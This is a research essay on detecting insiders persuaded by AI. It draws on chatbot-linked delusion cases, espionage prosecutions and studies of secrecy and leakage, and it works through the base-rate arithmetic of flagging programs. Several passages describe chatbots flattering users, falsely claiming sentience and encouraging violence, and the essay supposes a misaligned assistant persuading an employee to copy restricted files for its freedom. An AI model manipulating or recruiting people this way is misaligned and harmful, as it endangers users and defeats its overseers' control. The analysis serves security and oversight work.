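The psychiatrists disagreed about his diagnosis. One who had treated him thought he was psychotic, and that being lonely, depressed and suicidal made him especially vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. The prosecution's expert thought he was not psychotic, but agreed that the chatbot's supportive replies might have strengthened his intentions. The court's findings support the view that Replika reinforced his plan, but not that it created the plan.

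He showed many of the classic signs, most of them before he used the chatbot. His twin sister had left for university, his grandmother had died, and he seemed isolated and frustrated. A psychiatrist recorded that he lost weight and that his family noticed his lack of energy. His family had less chance of seeing the plan itself, because he had the crossbow delivered to a workplace and told them he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines. Fortune (2023) reports that he said he had shared the idea only with Sarai. He sent a video about it to his sister and about thirty other people on Christmas morning, four minutes before he surrendered.

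The court gave him a nine-year sentence and sent him back to a secure hospital to continue treatment.

### Inside the chat logs

Chail's clearest warnings were in messages that no other person was reading. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbot logs from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm linked to chatbots. The users or their families provided the logs, some in response to a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support organisation.

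The logs contain 391,562 messages, or about 20,600 per person, counting both sides of the conversations. The researchers developed 28 codes, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts", and had an AI model check every message for them. They also coded 560 messages themselves, and the model's codes matched theirs nearly as well as theirs matched one another's.

About 15.5 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages, and more than 80 per cent of their messages showed markers of sycophancy. Experiments have linked sycophancy to stronger convictions. Messages that declared romantic interest or claimed sentience were much more common in longer conversations, but the researchers could not tell whether these messages kept people talking or long conversations produced them.

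When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. One user came to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and concluded that they had to kill its employees. This user also felt watched and later died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The user's concern for AI had become a grievance against the company that made it, as Lemoine's had, though in a far more extreme form.

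These figures count messages, but an insider threat program needs the number of people who showed each sign. Very heavy use is obvious from the logs. Sleep loss appears only if someone mentions it or the message times suggest it, and withdrawal from friends is even harder to see. The survey asked for a few demographic details and a description of what had happened, but every question was optional, and the Human Line Project passed on no demographics. The study is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many of the 19 had stopped sleeping, withdrawn from other people or received an earlier diagnosis.

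*DelusionEval* (2026) notes that clinicians have published a growing number of reports on psychiatric harm after sustained chatbot use. In one of the larger reviews, which Moore and colleagues cite, Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot might have played a harmful role. But people in psychiatric records have already come to a psychiatrist's attention, so a high rate of earlier illness among them would not show that chatbots mainly influence people who are already ill.

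### Which signs came first, and who saw them

These cases lack the signs that come from a human recruiter. Nobody reported secret meetings, gifts or unexplained money. The other classic signs appeared in some cases but not others, and often someone other than an employer was best placed to notice them.

| Case | What showed | Who could see it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine | A memo, arguments with managers, a mass email | Executives and colleagues, later the public | Weeks before he went to the press |
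| Lopez's Reddit users | New interests, frequent posts, AI-written text | Anyone who read the account | Often within weeks of the "awakening" |
| Chail, troubles | Isolation, low energy, weight loss | His family, at least in part | Some before he used Replika |
| Chail, intentions | Statements that he was an assassin | Only the chatbot, until the last morning | From 20 days before his arrest |
| Moore and colleagues' participants | Delusional statements, very long conversations | Anyone with access to the logs | During the conversations |

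Chail was under stress and ill before he used the chatbot, and Lopez suspected that the same was often true of the Reddit users. Journalists reported no divorce, debt or similar crisis in Lemoine's life before he began talking to LaMDA, though they may not have asked. His is only one case, but it fits the experiments in which people without obvious troubles changed their minds, and he took far greater risks than any of the volunteers did.

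Two new signs stand out, but neither would work well on its own. The first is heavy use of a chatbot. Lemoine exchanged thousands of messages with LaMDA, Chail talked to Sarai nearly every night, and the people in Moore and colleagues' study wrote at enormous length. But for Lemoine this was part of the job, as it is for many people at AI companies. The second is a belief that an AI is a person, which Lemoine, many of the Reddit users and at least some of the people in the chat logs shared. Loyal employees may believe this too, and watching for it risks silencing them, just as watching for doubts about AI does.

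People's actions in response to the belief are more informative, because loyal employees rarely contact a lawyer on a chatbot's behalf or pass on its encoded messages. But a person who does either is already acting for the AI, so these signs come late, like the unauthorised copying in the espionage cases.

### The people who stayed quiet

All of this evidence comes from people who attracted attention. Lemoine went to the press, Lopez's users posted in public, and police arrested Chail. Participants in the chat-log study had to say they had been harmed, or have a relative who thought so. Someone who was still convinced and content would have had little reason to take part. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs without evidence of delusions, so the study could not have included a person whom a chatbot had persuaded of something unusual but reasonable.

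A covert accomplice would be missing from the known cases for the same reasons. Suppose that chatbots win 1,000 people over to a cause and 100 of them develop delusions. Families, doctors or journalists notice 50 of those 100, but only nine of the other 900. Of the 59 known cases, 85 per cent would then have delusions, compared with 10 per cent of everyone persuaded. A researcher who studied only the known cases might conclude that people persuaded by chatbots are easy to spot, when nearly all of them had gone unnoticed.

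These numbers are invented, and the quiet group might be very small. Perhaps people who take up a chatbot's cause usually want to talk about it, as Lemoine and the Reddit users did. Chail's case shows that someone can instead confide in the chatbot and deceive everyone else, but he was ill and already had a plan when he started using the chatbot.

To learn how common quiet converts are, researchers would need to choose chatbot users at random, before knowing what happened to them, and ask what they had come to believe and what they had done about it. Even then, someone secretly helping an AI might not answer truthfully.

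## What did insiders recruited online by people leave behind?

An insider may lie about helping a recruiter, but investigators can sometimes obtain their messages. US prosecutors have described such messages in three recent cases where the insider knew the recruiter mainly online. David Slater passed secrets to a contact from a dating site, Korbein Schultz sold documents to an online client, and Jinchao Wei sold documents to a man who had approached him on social media. These are the best-documented cases involving human recruiters to compare with recruitment by an AI.

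Schultz, Wei and Slater had no reported grievance or personal crisis before the first contact. Schultz and Wei left evidence of payments and copied files, but Slater left little besides the online conversation.

### Slater's correspondent

Slater retired from the US Army as a lieutenant colonel at the end of 2020. In August 2021 he began a civilian Air Force job at Strategic Command in Nebraska, with a Top Secret clearance. From about February 2022, he attended classified briefings on Russia's war in Ukraine. Over the same period he exchanged emails and dating-site messages with someone who claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine.

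The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America vs. David Franklin Slater* (2024), quotes nine of the correspondent's messages. On 7 March she asked whether he trusted a claim about Russian troop numbers. On 11 March she asked what was on the screens in "the special room". On 15 March she noted that he had told her about a NATO trip before the Ukrainian news did, and called him "my secret informant love". By 23 March she hoped he would pass on news right away, and in April she remembered which day he was working in the operations centre.

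Prosecutors identified two classified disclosures by a civilian, one on 28 March about military targets and one on 13 April about Russian capabilities. He also passed on US officials' travel plans, according to Brading's *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*.

Prosecutors mentioned no payment. In her messages, she offered him affection and a sense of importance. She also appealed to a cause, since Russia had invaded the country she claimed to live in and his government was helping to defend it. He may have felt that he was helping an ally, but this is a guess, because the indictment quotes only her side of the conversation.

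The messages ended around April 2022, about when he left the classified workspace. Agents arrested him almost two years later, on 2 March 2024, according to the Justice Department. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in July 2025, and prosecutors dropped two other counts, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Former StratCom employee pleads guilty to disclosing classified information about Russia-Ukraine war* (2025). He received 70 months in prison and a $25,000 fine.

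### Schultz's client

Schultz was an Army sergeant and intelligence analyst whose duties included looking after classified documents and training other soldiers to handle them. Soon after he received a Top Secret clearance, a supposed client from a geopolitical consulting firm contacted him through a freelancing website, according to the Justice Department.

The first task could have passed for ordinary freelance writing. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Korbein Schultz* (2024), the indictment in his case, gives a date for each step:

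- **25 June 2022:** The client asks what Russia's war in Ukraine could teach the United States about defending Taiwan.
- **6 July:** Schultz sends a draft and receives $200. Two days later, he says he would like a long-term partnership.
- **12 July:** The client asks for documents that are not public and warns that public ones will earn less.
- **27 July:** The client offers more money for "internal-only" material. Schultz downloads a document about a rocket artillery system from a government computer system and sends it.
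- **4 to 9 August:** He sends images from restricted documents about a rescue helicopter, the F-22 fighter and intercontinental ballistic missiles.
- **27 September:** The client suggests finding another partner. The next day, Schultz says he has a "buddy" who is interested in writing reports.

The move from an essay to a restricted file took about a month. The downloads listed in the indictment total about 220 documents between July 2022 and June 2023, including 77 in the first 31 days. He passed on at least 92 sensitive documents in all.

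He received about $42,000 in 14 payments, averaging $3,000 each. When the client mentioned a possible higher payment, he replied that he needed to get his "other BMW back". He might have had money trouble, or he might just have liked cars.

Agents arrested him in March 2024, about 21 months after the first task. He pleaded guilty that August and received an 84-month sentence.

### Wei's naval enthusiast

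Wei was a machinist's mate on the USS Essex, an amphibious assault ship based in San Diego. On 14 February 2022, a Chinese intelligence officer approached him on social media, posing as a naval enthusiast who worked for a state-owned shipbuilder. The Justice Department's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years for Spying* (2026) summarises the trial evidence.

Eight days after the first contact, Wei no longer believed the pretext. He told a friend in the Navy that the man was "extremely suspicious" and would pay him $500 to report which ships were in port, and he said this was obviously espionage. His friend suggested deleting the contact, but the next day Wei moved the conversation to an encrypted app he thought safer and began to spy.

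Wei started with photographs, videos and ship locations, then sold about 60 technical and operating manuals, at least 30 of them in one of his larger thefts. The officer, whom Wei came to call "Big Brother Andy", paid him more than $12,000 over 18 months and gave him a new phone and computer.

Agents arrested Wei in August 2023 as he arrived for work. A jury convicted him two years later, and a judge sentenced him to 200 months in prison in January 2026.

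Wei wrote in a letter to the judge that he had believed the man was a friend who shared his maritime interest, The Washington Times reported. Newsday quoted him as blaming "introversion and loneliness". Loneliness may well have mattered, but he was asking for leniency when he wrote, and he had recognised the espionage within days.

### Which classic signs appeared?

The table covers every sign that prosecutors or reporters described, whether or not anyone could see it at the time. "Unreported" means they did not mention the sign, which may still have been present.

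| Sign | Slater | Schultz | Wei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressor before the first contact | Unreported | Unreported | Loneliness, by his own later account |
| Grievance against the employer or government | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported |
| Foreign contact | Present, online | Present, online | Present, online |
| Meetings with the recruiter | Unreported | Unreported; the client proposed one overseas | Unreported; the officer proposed one in China |
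| Payment | Unreported | Present, about $42,000 | Present, more than $12,000 |
| Conspicuous spending | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported |
| Copying restricted files | Unreported | Present | Present |
| Seeking material outside the job | Apparently absent | Probably present | Unclear |
| Hiding the relationship | Unreported | Present | Present |

Only one cell suggests a true absence. Slater's known disclosures came from briefings he attended for his job, so he apparently had no need to look elsewhere. Schultz worked for an infantry battalion and probably didn't need manuals on fighter jets and nuclear missiles for his work.

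The lack of recorded grievances is weak evidence that the men were content. Prosecutors have to prove what a defendant did, and they have little reason to investigate whether he resented his manager. A PERSEREC researcher or a psychologist who interviewed the three men might be able to fill in several of these cells.

All three had training that should have helped them recognise an approach. Slater completed seven courses on handling secrets and foreign intelligence threats within three days in August 2021. Wei had recently received Navy training on foreign recruitment, and he read a press release about another sailor convicted of espionage. Schultz had already been working for his client for about eight months when he signed a memorandum in February 2023 promising to report suspicious approaches within 24 hours.

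### What other people knew before the arrests

Most of the detail comes from messages, payment records and download logs, which colleagues would not normally see. Other people did see a few signs before the arrests.

Wei's friend had the clearest warning, since he heard about the suspicious contact, the payment and the request to report on ships before Wei began to spy. Prosecutors did not mention the friend reporting this to security staff, and the spying went on for about a year and a half. NBC DFW's *US Navy sailor's mom encouraged him to pass military details to China* reports that, at a 2023 hearing, a prosecutor said Wei's mother had also known and had encouraged him because spying might help him get a job with the Chinese government.

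Schultz tried to draw in a friend, another Army intelligence analyst, who worked for the command that covers China. The friend sent Schultz a file in October 2022 and a paper on military lessons in November. Schultz and the client had agreed to recruit the friend in a "nice and slow fashion", so the friend may have thought he was only helping with some writing.

There is no public sign that anyone at Strategic Command knew about Slater's correspondent. If he seemed especially interested in the Ukraine briefings, his colleagues would have had an innocent explanation, since he was supposed to attend them and the war had just begun.

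Other signs were on government computer systems, where monitoring could have found them before the arrests. Schultz downloaded about 28 documents in one day in May 2023, and he once emailed a restricted document from his Army account to his personal one. Wei took thousands of pages from restricted Navy systems. It is unclear whether any software flagged these actions.

The number of downloads would not have been enough to identify Schultz, because 220 documents in just under a year may be normal for an analyst. The documents' subjects were more unusual for someone in his post. To notice this, a program would need information on what his job required as well as how much he copied.

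### What led investigators to them

The Justice Department did not say in its indictments or announcements what first made investigators suspect any of the three men. The cases therefore can't show whether a classic warning sign, a tip or something else exposed them.

A court ruling gives a partial clue to how investigators found Wei. In *Order Denying Defendant's (1) Motion for Disclosure of FISA Related Materials*, the trial judge, Huff, refused his requests to see material connected with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and to exclude evidence derived from electronic surveillance. Investigators had therefore probably been monitoring his communications, or someone else's, before they arrested him. They may have found him by watching the Chinese officer rather than by noticing anything about Wei. The Justice Department's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying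 for China* quotes an FBI official as saying that the bureau cannot make public everything it does against Chinese intelligence.

If investigators did start with the recruiter, monitoring only employees would have missed an important source of evidence. A human officer who approaches many people online risks exposing all of them if his accounts come under surveillance. A misaligned AI that approached many employees could expose them in a similar way if its developer examined its conversations.

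The arrests did not deter Schultz for long. On 10 August 2023, he and his client discussed the recent arrests of two Navy sailors, almost certainly Wei and Wenheng Zhao, whom agents had arrested at about the same time. The client urged more care. A month later, Schultz wrote that they could "start back working" once he returned from an overseas deployment.

### Technology before these cases

These three men belong to a longer trend. Herbig compares how spies used information and communications technology, grouping them by the decade they began spying, and concludes that they have "moved with the times" and use whatever technical and online advantages they can get. The comparison covers Americans who began spying between 1947 and 2015, so it ends before all three of these cases.

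Using a computer to spy is different from meeting a recruiter through one. Herbig discusses how technology has changed the way people gather, store and send information, but a spy could do all of that online after a traditional recruitment. Even among people who began spying in 1990 or later, volunteers most often started by contacting a foreign embassy. For Slater, Schultz and Wei, the relationship with the recruiter itself began online.

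Herbig also says human spies might become obsolete because foreign governments could steal so much directly over computer networks. The recruiters in these cases evidently still found people useful, because Slater could relay what he heard in a briefing and Wei could photograph his ship.

### Without the money and the foreign contact

These cases show that a recruiter can do most of the recruiting and handling without meeting the insider in person. Schultz's client used online messages to set tasks, negotiate prices, give advice on secrecy and discuss a second recruit. In Slater's case, affectionate messages seem to have been enough.

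This weakens SCSP's argument that an algorithm could not build the trust needed for betrayal, at least if that trust is supposed to depend on meeting in person. It does not refute the argument, because all three men presumably thought they were dealing with a human. Wei also exchanged phone calls and voice messages with his handler.

The comparison is also imperfect because Schultz and Wei mainly sold information. Neither seems to have adopted his recruiter's cause, so they were not persuaded insiders in the sense used here. Slater may be closer, if he acted out of sympathy for Ukraine, and he left the fewest reported signs of the three. His case is a reason to doubt that an insider who acts from affection or conviction would leave as much evidence as one who sells files.

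Each of these recruiters was, or claimed to be, a person living abroad, so Slater's relationship with his correspondent was of a kind he had to report. In the other two cases, payments gave investigators a second trail. If an AI assistant supplied by the employer persuaded an insider, there might be no foreign contact or payment to find.

If an AI had persuaded each man to do the same things without paying him, the evidence would still include Schultz's downloads, Wei's copied manuals and Wei's confession to his friend. In Slater's case, the conversation would be almost the only evidence. If he had been talking to a workplace assistant, his employer might have had that conversation on record from the first day, even if no one read it.

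## Does keeping the commitment secret produce signs of its own?

A covert accomplice with no foreign contacts and no traceable payments would still have a secret to keep, and keeping it might affect their behaviour. There is good evidence that people often think about their secrets, and that many people who plan violence tell somebody beforehand. The evidence that colleagues can see the strain of secrecy is much weaker, and colleagues who do notice something often don't report it.

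### Why a hidden commitment might show

Suppose Nadia, the antenna designer, has come to believe that her AI assistant deserves its freedom and has started copying restricted files for it. She was happy at work, had no debts and never met a recruiter. But she now has to behave as if the assistant were only a tool. When a colleague asks why she was in the office on Sunday, she lies and then has to remember the lie. She worries whenever the security team announces a review. She may also want to tell someone, because she thinks she is doing something important and nobody knows about it.

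This argument does not depend on how the insider came to hold her belief. If it is right, the behavioural signs of keeping a secret would be about as common among covert accomplices of an AI as among spies with a human handler. Checking for foreign contacts, by contrast, might catch a much smaller share of the accomplices than of the spies.

But the signs are useful only if Nadia's secret changes how she behaves or what she says, and someone notices the change and reports it. Researchers have studied each of these steps in people with other kinds of secrets.

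### What ordinary secrets do to people

Psychologists used to study secrecy mainly as something that happens in conversation. In one experiment, volunteers had to keep the word "mountain" secret. In another, women with eating disorders hid their condition from the person they were talking to. *The Experience of Secrecy* (Slepian, Chun and Mason, 2017) reviews this work, which found that hiding something during a conversation is tiring and can make people more anxious and the conversation worse. If Nadia had to do this all day, her colleagues might well notice.

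Slepian and his co-authors thought this approach missed most of what having a secret is like. They define secrecy as the intention to conceal information, which a person can have while alone. They asked 2,000 people to describe a secret and sorted the answers into 38 categories, including theft, infidelity, hidden beliefs and planned marriage proposals. When they gave the list to new groups of 200 people, at least 96 per cent of each group had a current secret from it. The average person had about 13, including five they had told nobody.

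Two of the groups also estimated how often in the past month they had hidden each secret from someone in conversation, and how often it had come to mind at other times. They had hidden a typical secret about twice (1.8 times in one group and 2.4 in the other) and thought about it four to five times. Surprises for other people were the only kind of secret that people hid more often than they thought about.

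Nadia might have to hide her commitment more often, because she works beside the people she is deceiving. Bianchi, Greenaway and colleagues (2024), in *Secrecy in Everyday Life*, tracked people's secrets from day to day and found that they were more likely to conceal a secret when they were with the person they were keeping it from. But most people already hide things often. Someone with 13 secrets who hides each of them twice a month hides something almost every day, so one more secret might not stand out.

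Participants in the 2017 research also rated how each secret affected their lives, from −6 (much worse) to 6 (much better). The number of times they had hidden a secret made no detectable difference to the rating, but the more often it came to mind, the more harm they thought it did. This link was weak. In one analysis, each extra thought per month went with a rating 0.02 points lower, so 30 extra thoughts a month would go with a rating only 0.6 points lower.

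Slepian, Kirby and Kalokerinos (2020) cite studies that link secrecy to depression, anxiety and poorer physical health. These are correlations, and people who are already depressed may want to hide more or may dwell more on what they hide.

*The Nature and Consequences of Mind-Wandering to Secrets* reports a two-week diary study of 240 people and a one-week study that repeatedly asked 207 people about their thoughts and moods. People felt worse when a secret came to mind unprompted, but not when they thought about it deliberately. In the second study, they also felt worse about two hours after an unprompted thought.

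Nadia's secret might therefore lower her mood and distract her from her work. But these findings come from people's reports of their own feelings, and someone can feel bad without showing it. Even if her colleagues noticed her distraction, they could not tell whether she was thinking about stolen files, a sick parent or a surprise party. As a warning sign, distraction is likely to have a high false-alarm rate, since nearly everyone has secrets and people get distracted for many other reasons.

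### Telling someone

A confession would be much more informative than a low mood. Researchers who study attacks call it "leakage" when a person reveals extreme views or an intention to cause harm, on purpose or by accident. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) examined 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone. In 79 per cent of cases, other people knew about the person's commitment to an extremist ideology. In 64 per cent, family or friends knew that the person intended to engage in terrorism.

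Later studies found lower rates, partly because they counted different things. A 2016 study by RUSI, a British defence think tank, found leakage by 46 per cent of lone-actor terrorists. The rate was similar for religiously inspired and right-wing attackers, but friends and family received 45 per cent of the leakage by religiously inspired attackers and only 18 per cent of that by right-wing ones. A program that relied on worried relatives would therefore hear about some kinds of attacker much more often than others.

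*Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* covers 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Of these, 79 had told someone they intended to do harm, usually in person. Only 35 described a specific plan for a mass shooting. The other 44 spoke more vaguely about violence, which would have given listeners less reason to call the police.

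Security Magazine's *Refining Insider Threat Profiles* cites research by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University on insider incidents at financial firms. In 85 per cent of the attacks on computer systems, a colleague, friend or relative knew something about the insider's plans or activities. But in the Resource Exfiltration Project, only a quarter of the people who took defence material told anyone besides an accomplice or handler.

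| Study | People or attacks | Share | What the study counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Magazine | Insider attacks on IT systems at financial firms | 85% | Someone had full or partial knowledge of plans, intentions or activities |
| Gill, Horgan and Deckert | 119 lone-actor terrorists | 64% | Family or friends knew of the specific intent |
| RUSI | Lone-actor terrorists | 46% | The person revealed extreme views or an intention to act |
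| *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* | 170 mass shooters | 46% | The person communicated an intent to do harm |
| Jaros and colleagues | 83 people who took defence material | 25% | The person told someone other than an accomplice or handler |

The lowest figure is probably the best guide to a covert accomplice. A spy may need to keep the secret for years, whereas an attacker needs secrecy only until the attack and may want the public to know why he did it. Nadia's position is much like the spy's if her assistant is trying to get more files.

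But the spy figure covers only people who were caught. Spies who tell nobody are more likely to escape, so the figure may make spies seem more talkative than they are. The figure for mass shooters mostly avoids this problem, because the shooting reveals the shooter. Terrorism studies that include failed plots may have a similar bias to the spy figure. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists*, which used US court records of cases inspired by Islamic State, found that leakage was associated with contact with the FBI, as one would expect if talking about an attack attracted investigators.

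Most of these studies have no comparison group, so they can't show how often harmless people say similar things. Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *The Base Rate Study*, compared 125 lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 members of the public who answered an online survey. The terrorists showed most of the signs related to extremist contacts and leakage more often. But 12.8 per cent of the 706 survey respondents who were asked directly said they had expressed a desire to hurt others. Compared with the 46 per cent of mass shooters who communicated an intent to do harm, this suggests that such talk is three to four times as common among attackers. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and covered different populations.

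The survey also found that 22.6 per cent of the public knew of someone else's extremist ideology. This suggests that a program that asked for reports of unusual beliefs would receive a great many. The figure is not a false-alarm rate, because many people may know the same extremist. In an office of 50, one outspoken person could give 49 colleagues something to report.

Members of the public reported money problems, troubled relationships and deaths in the family more often than researchers found them among the terrorists. The terrorists did not necessarily have easier lives, since the public described their own lives, while the researchers, like those who studied known spies, had to rely on public sources that leave out many private troubles.

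### What imprisoned spies remember

Spies can usually describe what it was like to keep their secret only after their arrest. The psychiatrist David Charney interviewed three American spies, Earl Pitts, Robert Hanssen and Brian Regan, after joining their defence teams. He concluded that spies tend to go through similar stages whatever their motive. Charney and Irvin summarise his account in a 2016 article, also called *The Psychology of Espionage*.

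Charney describes ten stages in a spy's life. The first is the early experiences that make a person vulnerable, and the last is "brooding in jail". The person feels like a failure, comes under growing stress and reaches a crisis, and spying seems to offer a way out. At first it restores the person's sense of worth, but second thoughts and regret follow. The person often goes on to have a long career as a spy, with dormant periods. Over time the spy feels trapped and lonely and comes to depend on the handler. Charney believes the right incentives could persuade a spy to confess at some of these stages.

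An earlier government study, Project Slammer, reached a partly different conclusion. Its researchers interviewed 30 imprisoned spies at length, along with people who had known them. According to its 1990 interim report, the excitement of deceiving others faded and stress increased, but the spies showed no remorse until after their arrest. Charney places remorse soon after recruitment. Both accounts could be right if spies feel regret early but hide it. In that case, colleagues would see at most the stress.

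Interviews like these have serious limits. Few spies are available, all of them have been caught, and some refuse. Those who agree have had time to reconsider what they did. As the article suggests, the three men may have been more open with Charney because he was on their defence teams, but a defendant also has reasons to express regret to someone helping with his case.

Charney's stages may also not apply to someone like Nadia. In his account, the decision to spy comes from "an intolerable sense of personal failure," and the later stages are part of coping with it. A contented employee who acts because she thinks an AI deserves to be free may have no such feeling. She might still feel trapped or lonely later, but his interviews give little reason to be confident that she would.

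Some people enjoy having a secret. Charney and Irvin describe spies who feel superior because they are fooling their colleagues. Wilder, a CIA psychologist, describes in *Why Spy Now?* (2017) how a person with psychopathic traits might relish the contrast between a dull office and an exciting secret life online, with admirers. An AI that praised Nadia for her courage could provide some of the same satisfaction. Her colleagues might then notice that she seemed happier, which would give them little reason to alert security.

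### Who notices, and who reports it

Even obvious signs can go unreported. Colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, a member of John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy, saw him monitor and copy a sensitive communications line without permission. They also saw classified papers in his locker and knew he took such material home, but they assumed he was trying to keep up with his work. Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003), in *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, contrast this with the case of Jonathan Pollard, a Navy analyst who spied for Israel. A co-worker reported seeing him carry a package of Top Secret material out of the building on a Friday afternoon, which led to his arrest.

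For their PERSEREC study, Wood and Marshall-Mies reviewed earlier research, spoke to security and personnel managers in 20 government agencies, and held focus groups with supervisors and employees. They found that supervisors made few reports and co-workers even fewer. One manager said that staff stuck together as a team and that "Big Brother is not the American way." As in the focus groups that Herbig describes, participants were more willing to report security violations than personal problems. They worried that reporting would harm a colleague or themselves, and they found the rules vague.

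The researchers recommended a clear list of behaviours that people must report. As a follow-up, *Reporting of Counterintelligence and Security Indicators by Supervisors and Coworkers* (Wood, Crawford and Lang, 2005) reviewed the existing rules, and PERSEREC produced such a list. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Personnel Security for Industry & Academia*, the list covers serious behaviours that require "little or no speculation" to report.

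A short list should make reporting easier and spare many innocent people from suspicion, but it also makes the behavioural signs of keeping a secret harder to detect. A co-worker who thinks Nadia seems tense or lonely would have to guess why, so the list would leave those signs out. Seeing her remove restricted files would give the co-worker something more useful to report.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, tested what employees do when the warning is much clearer. In 2020, its psychologists sent a series of three LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a company near Washington. The messages appeared to come from a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary, and each went further than the last. No more than 39 per cent of the employees reported them, according to MITRE's *Economic Espionage*. These employees had the evidence in writing, and reporting it would have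 hurt only a stranger.

If a quarter of covert accomplices told somebody, as in the Resource Exfiltration Project, and 39 per cent of the listeners reported it, security staff would hear about roughly one accomplice in ten. The real share could be lower, because reporting a friend is harder than reporting a stranger. It could be higher if accomplices told several people or if listeners took a confession more seriously than an odd message.

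A report can also get lost after someone notices the problem. *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019) compared Defense Department records of serious events, such as arrests and failed drug tests, with the department's database of security concerns about its personnel. Between 65 and 99 per cent of the events had no matching report, depending on the type of event and the matching method. At least 91 per cent of failed drug tests had none. Some reports may have existed under a different heading or date, but the gap is too large for that to be reassuring. A colleague's vague worry about Nadia is even less likely to reach the security system than a failed drug test.

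### Guilt, fear and a clear conscience

The strongest reason to doubt the residue argument is that a person who believes she is doing right may feel little guilt. Bianchi and colleagues found that people's minds were more likely to wander to secrets they felt negative about. If Nadia is proud of what she is doing, she may think about it less often when she is trying to work. She may also think about it mostly on purpose, while planning what to do next. In the diary research, deliberate thoughts about a secret were not followed by a worse mood. Slepian, Halevy and Galinsky (2019) point out that successfully hiding a secret can count as progress towards a goal.

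Ana Montes may not be typical of believers, but her long career as a spy for Cuba shows that someone can deceive others for years without showing signs clear enough to get them stopped.

However, Nadia could have a clear conscience and still fear losing her job, going to prison or failing the AI she wanted to help. Research on ordinary secrets is a poor guide to this fear because few such secrets could send a person to prison. The spies in Project Slammer are closer to her situation, and their stress increased even though they showed no remorse. This is some evidence that she would still be afraid, but it isn't evidence that her colleagues would recognise her fear.

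The residue argument doesn't apply to an open advocate such as Blake Lemoine or to an unwitting helper, since neither has a secret to keep. Either could acquire one later. An advocate might decide to act alone after her managers reject her memo, or a helper might discover that the AI lied to him and be too embarrassed to admit what he did. The advocate's colleagues would already know what she believed, and they might wonder why she had suddenly stopped talking about it.

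### Confiding in the AI

A person who wants to share a secret can tell a chatbot instead of another person. Jaswant Singh Chail said that until the morning of his arrest, he had told only his chatbot about his plan to kill the Queen. Nadia can talk to her assistant at any hour, without having to explain what she has done or fear a shocked reaction. Human handlers also listen to their sources' worries, but a spy may have to wait weeks for a meeting. If talking to the assistant satisfied Nadia's wish to confide, she might never say anything to her friends and colleagues.

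The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people came to seek personal advice from a flattering chatbot, gives this some support. But asking for advice is different from confessing a crime, and someone who confides in a chatbot might still want a human to know. The leakage studies can't answer the question because their cases predate long, convincing conversations with an AI. For example, the terrorists in the study by Clemmow and colleagues had all planned their attacks by the end of 2015.

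One reply is that withdrawing into the relationship with the AI would itself be visible. Nadia might stop having lunch with her team, lose interest in her friends and become irritable when she couldn't use the assistant. Wilder considers people especially vulnerable to being drawn into spying if most of their relationships are online and they find life there more rewarding than anything else. *Living with AI Companions* linked sustained companionship with chatbots to less contact with other people.

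But the users in Ibrahim's experiment did not withdraw in this way. Wilder also notes that some troubled people find company online that relieves their loneliness and steers them away from dangerous choices. At work, the hours Nadia spends with her assistant would look like part of her job. Withdrawal would be easier to see at home, but her family may have no reason to connect it with her employer's files.

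Withdrawal is therefore a possible sign of some covert accomplices, but it has many other causes, including depression, grief and exhaustion. It would make more sense for a colleague who notices it to ask Nadia how she is than to treat her as a suspect. Jeffrey Carney, an American convicted of espionage, said in a prison interview quoted by Wood and Marshall-Mies that he wished somebody had told his supervisor he was struggling. He thought this would have been "enough to stop the process, at least for a while." He may have been wrong, and Nadia might not think she had a problem, but a conversation with a colleague would let her hear from someone other than the assistant.

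## What would present programs catch, and what else could they look for?

An insider threat program has to decide which of several thousand employees to look at. If it relied on signs of personal trouble, such as withdrawal, it would investigate many loyal people and might never reach an employee whom an AI had persuaded. It would have a better chance of noticing what she did, such as copying files unrelated to her job, though often only after she had done it.

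Programs could improve their chances by examining the AI's conversations and requiring a second person to approve the most dangerous acts. Watching for employees who are fond of an AI would probably do more harm than good.

### One insider among 5,000

Suppose an organisation has 5,000 staff, one of whom is a recruited insider, and combines its indicators into a single flag. The flag has a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, so about 100 of the 4,999 loyal employees have it. The chance that a flagged person is the insider is:

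(h × p) ÷ (h × p + f × (1 − p))

Here h is the hit rate, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of staff who are insiders, in this case 1 in 5,000. The top of the fraction is the share of all staff who are insiders and have the flag, and the bottom is the share who have the flag, whether or not they are insiders.

| Hit rate | Loyal employees with the flag | Chance that a flagged person is the insider |
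|---|---|---|
| 60% | About 100 | 0.6% |
| 10% | About 100 | 0.1% |
| 2% | About 100 | 0.02% |

In the last row, a flagged person is no more likely to be the insider than a randomly chosen employee. Security staff could not easily notice this, because they would still have about 100 people to investigate.

A hit rate of 60 per cent is generous for signs of personal trouble. Debt, the most common sign in Herbig's study of American spies, appeared in only a third of cases. The first row might still be roughly right if an AI picked out an employee because her marriage was failing, but the last row would be closer if it persuaded someone with no visible troubles.

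Even in the first row, one analyst would need about five weeks to assess everyone with the flag, because the scoring tool based on the critical pathway takes about two hours per person. There would also be a 40 per cent chance that the insider was not among the people flagged.

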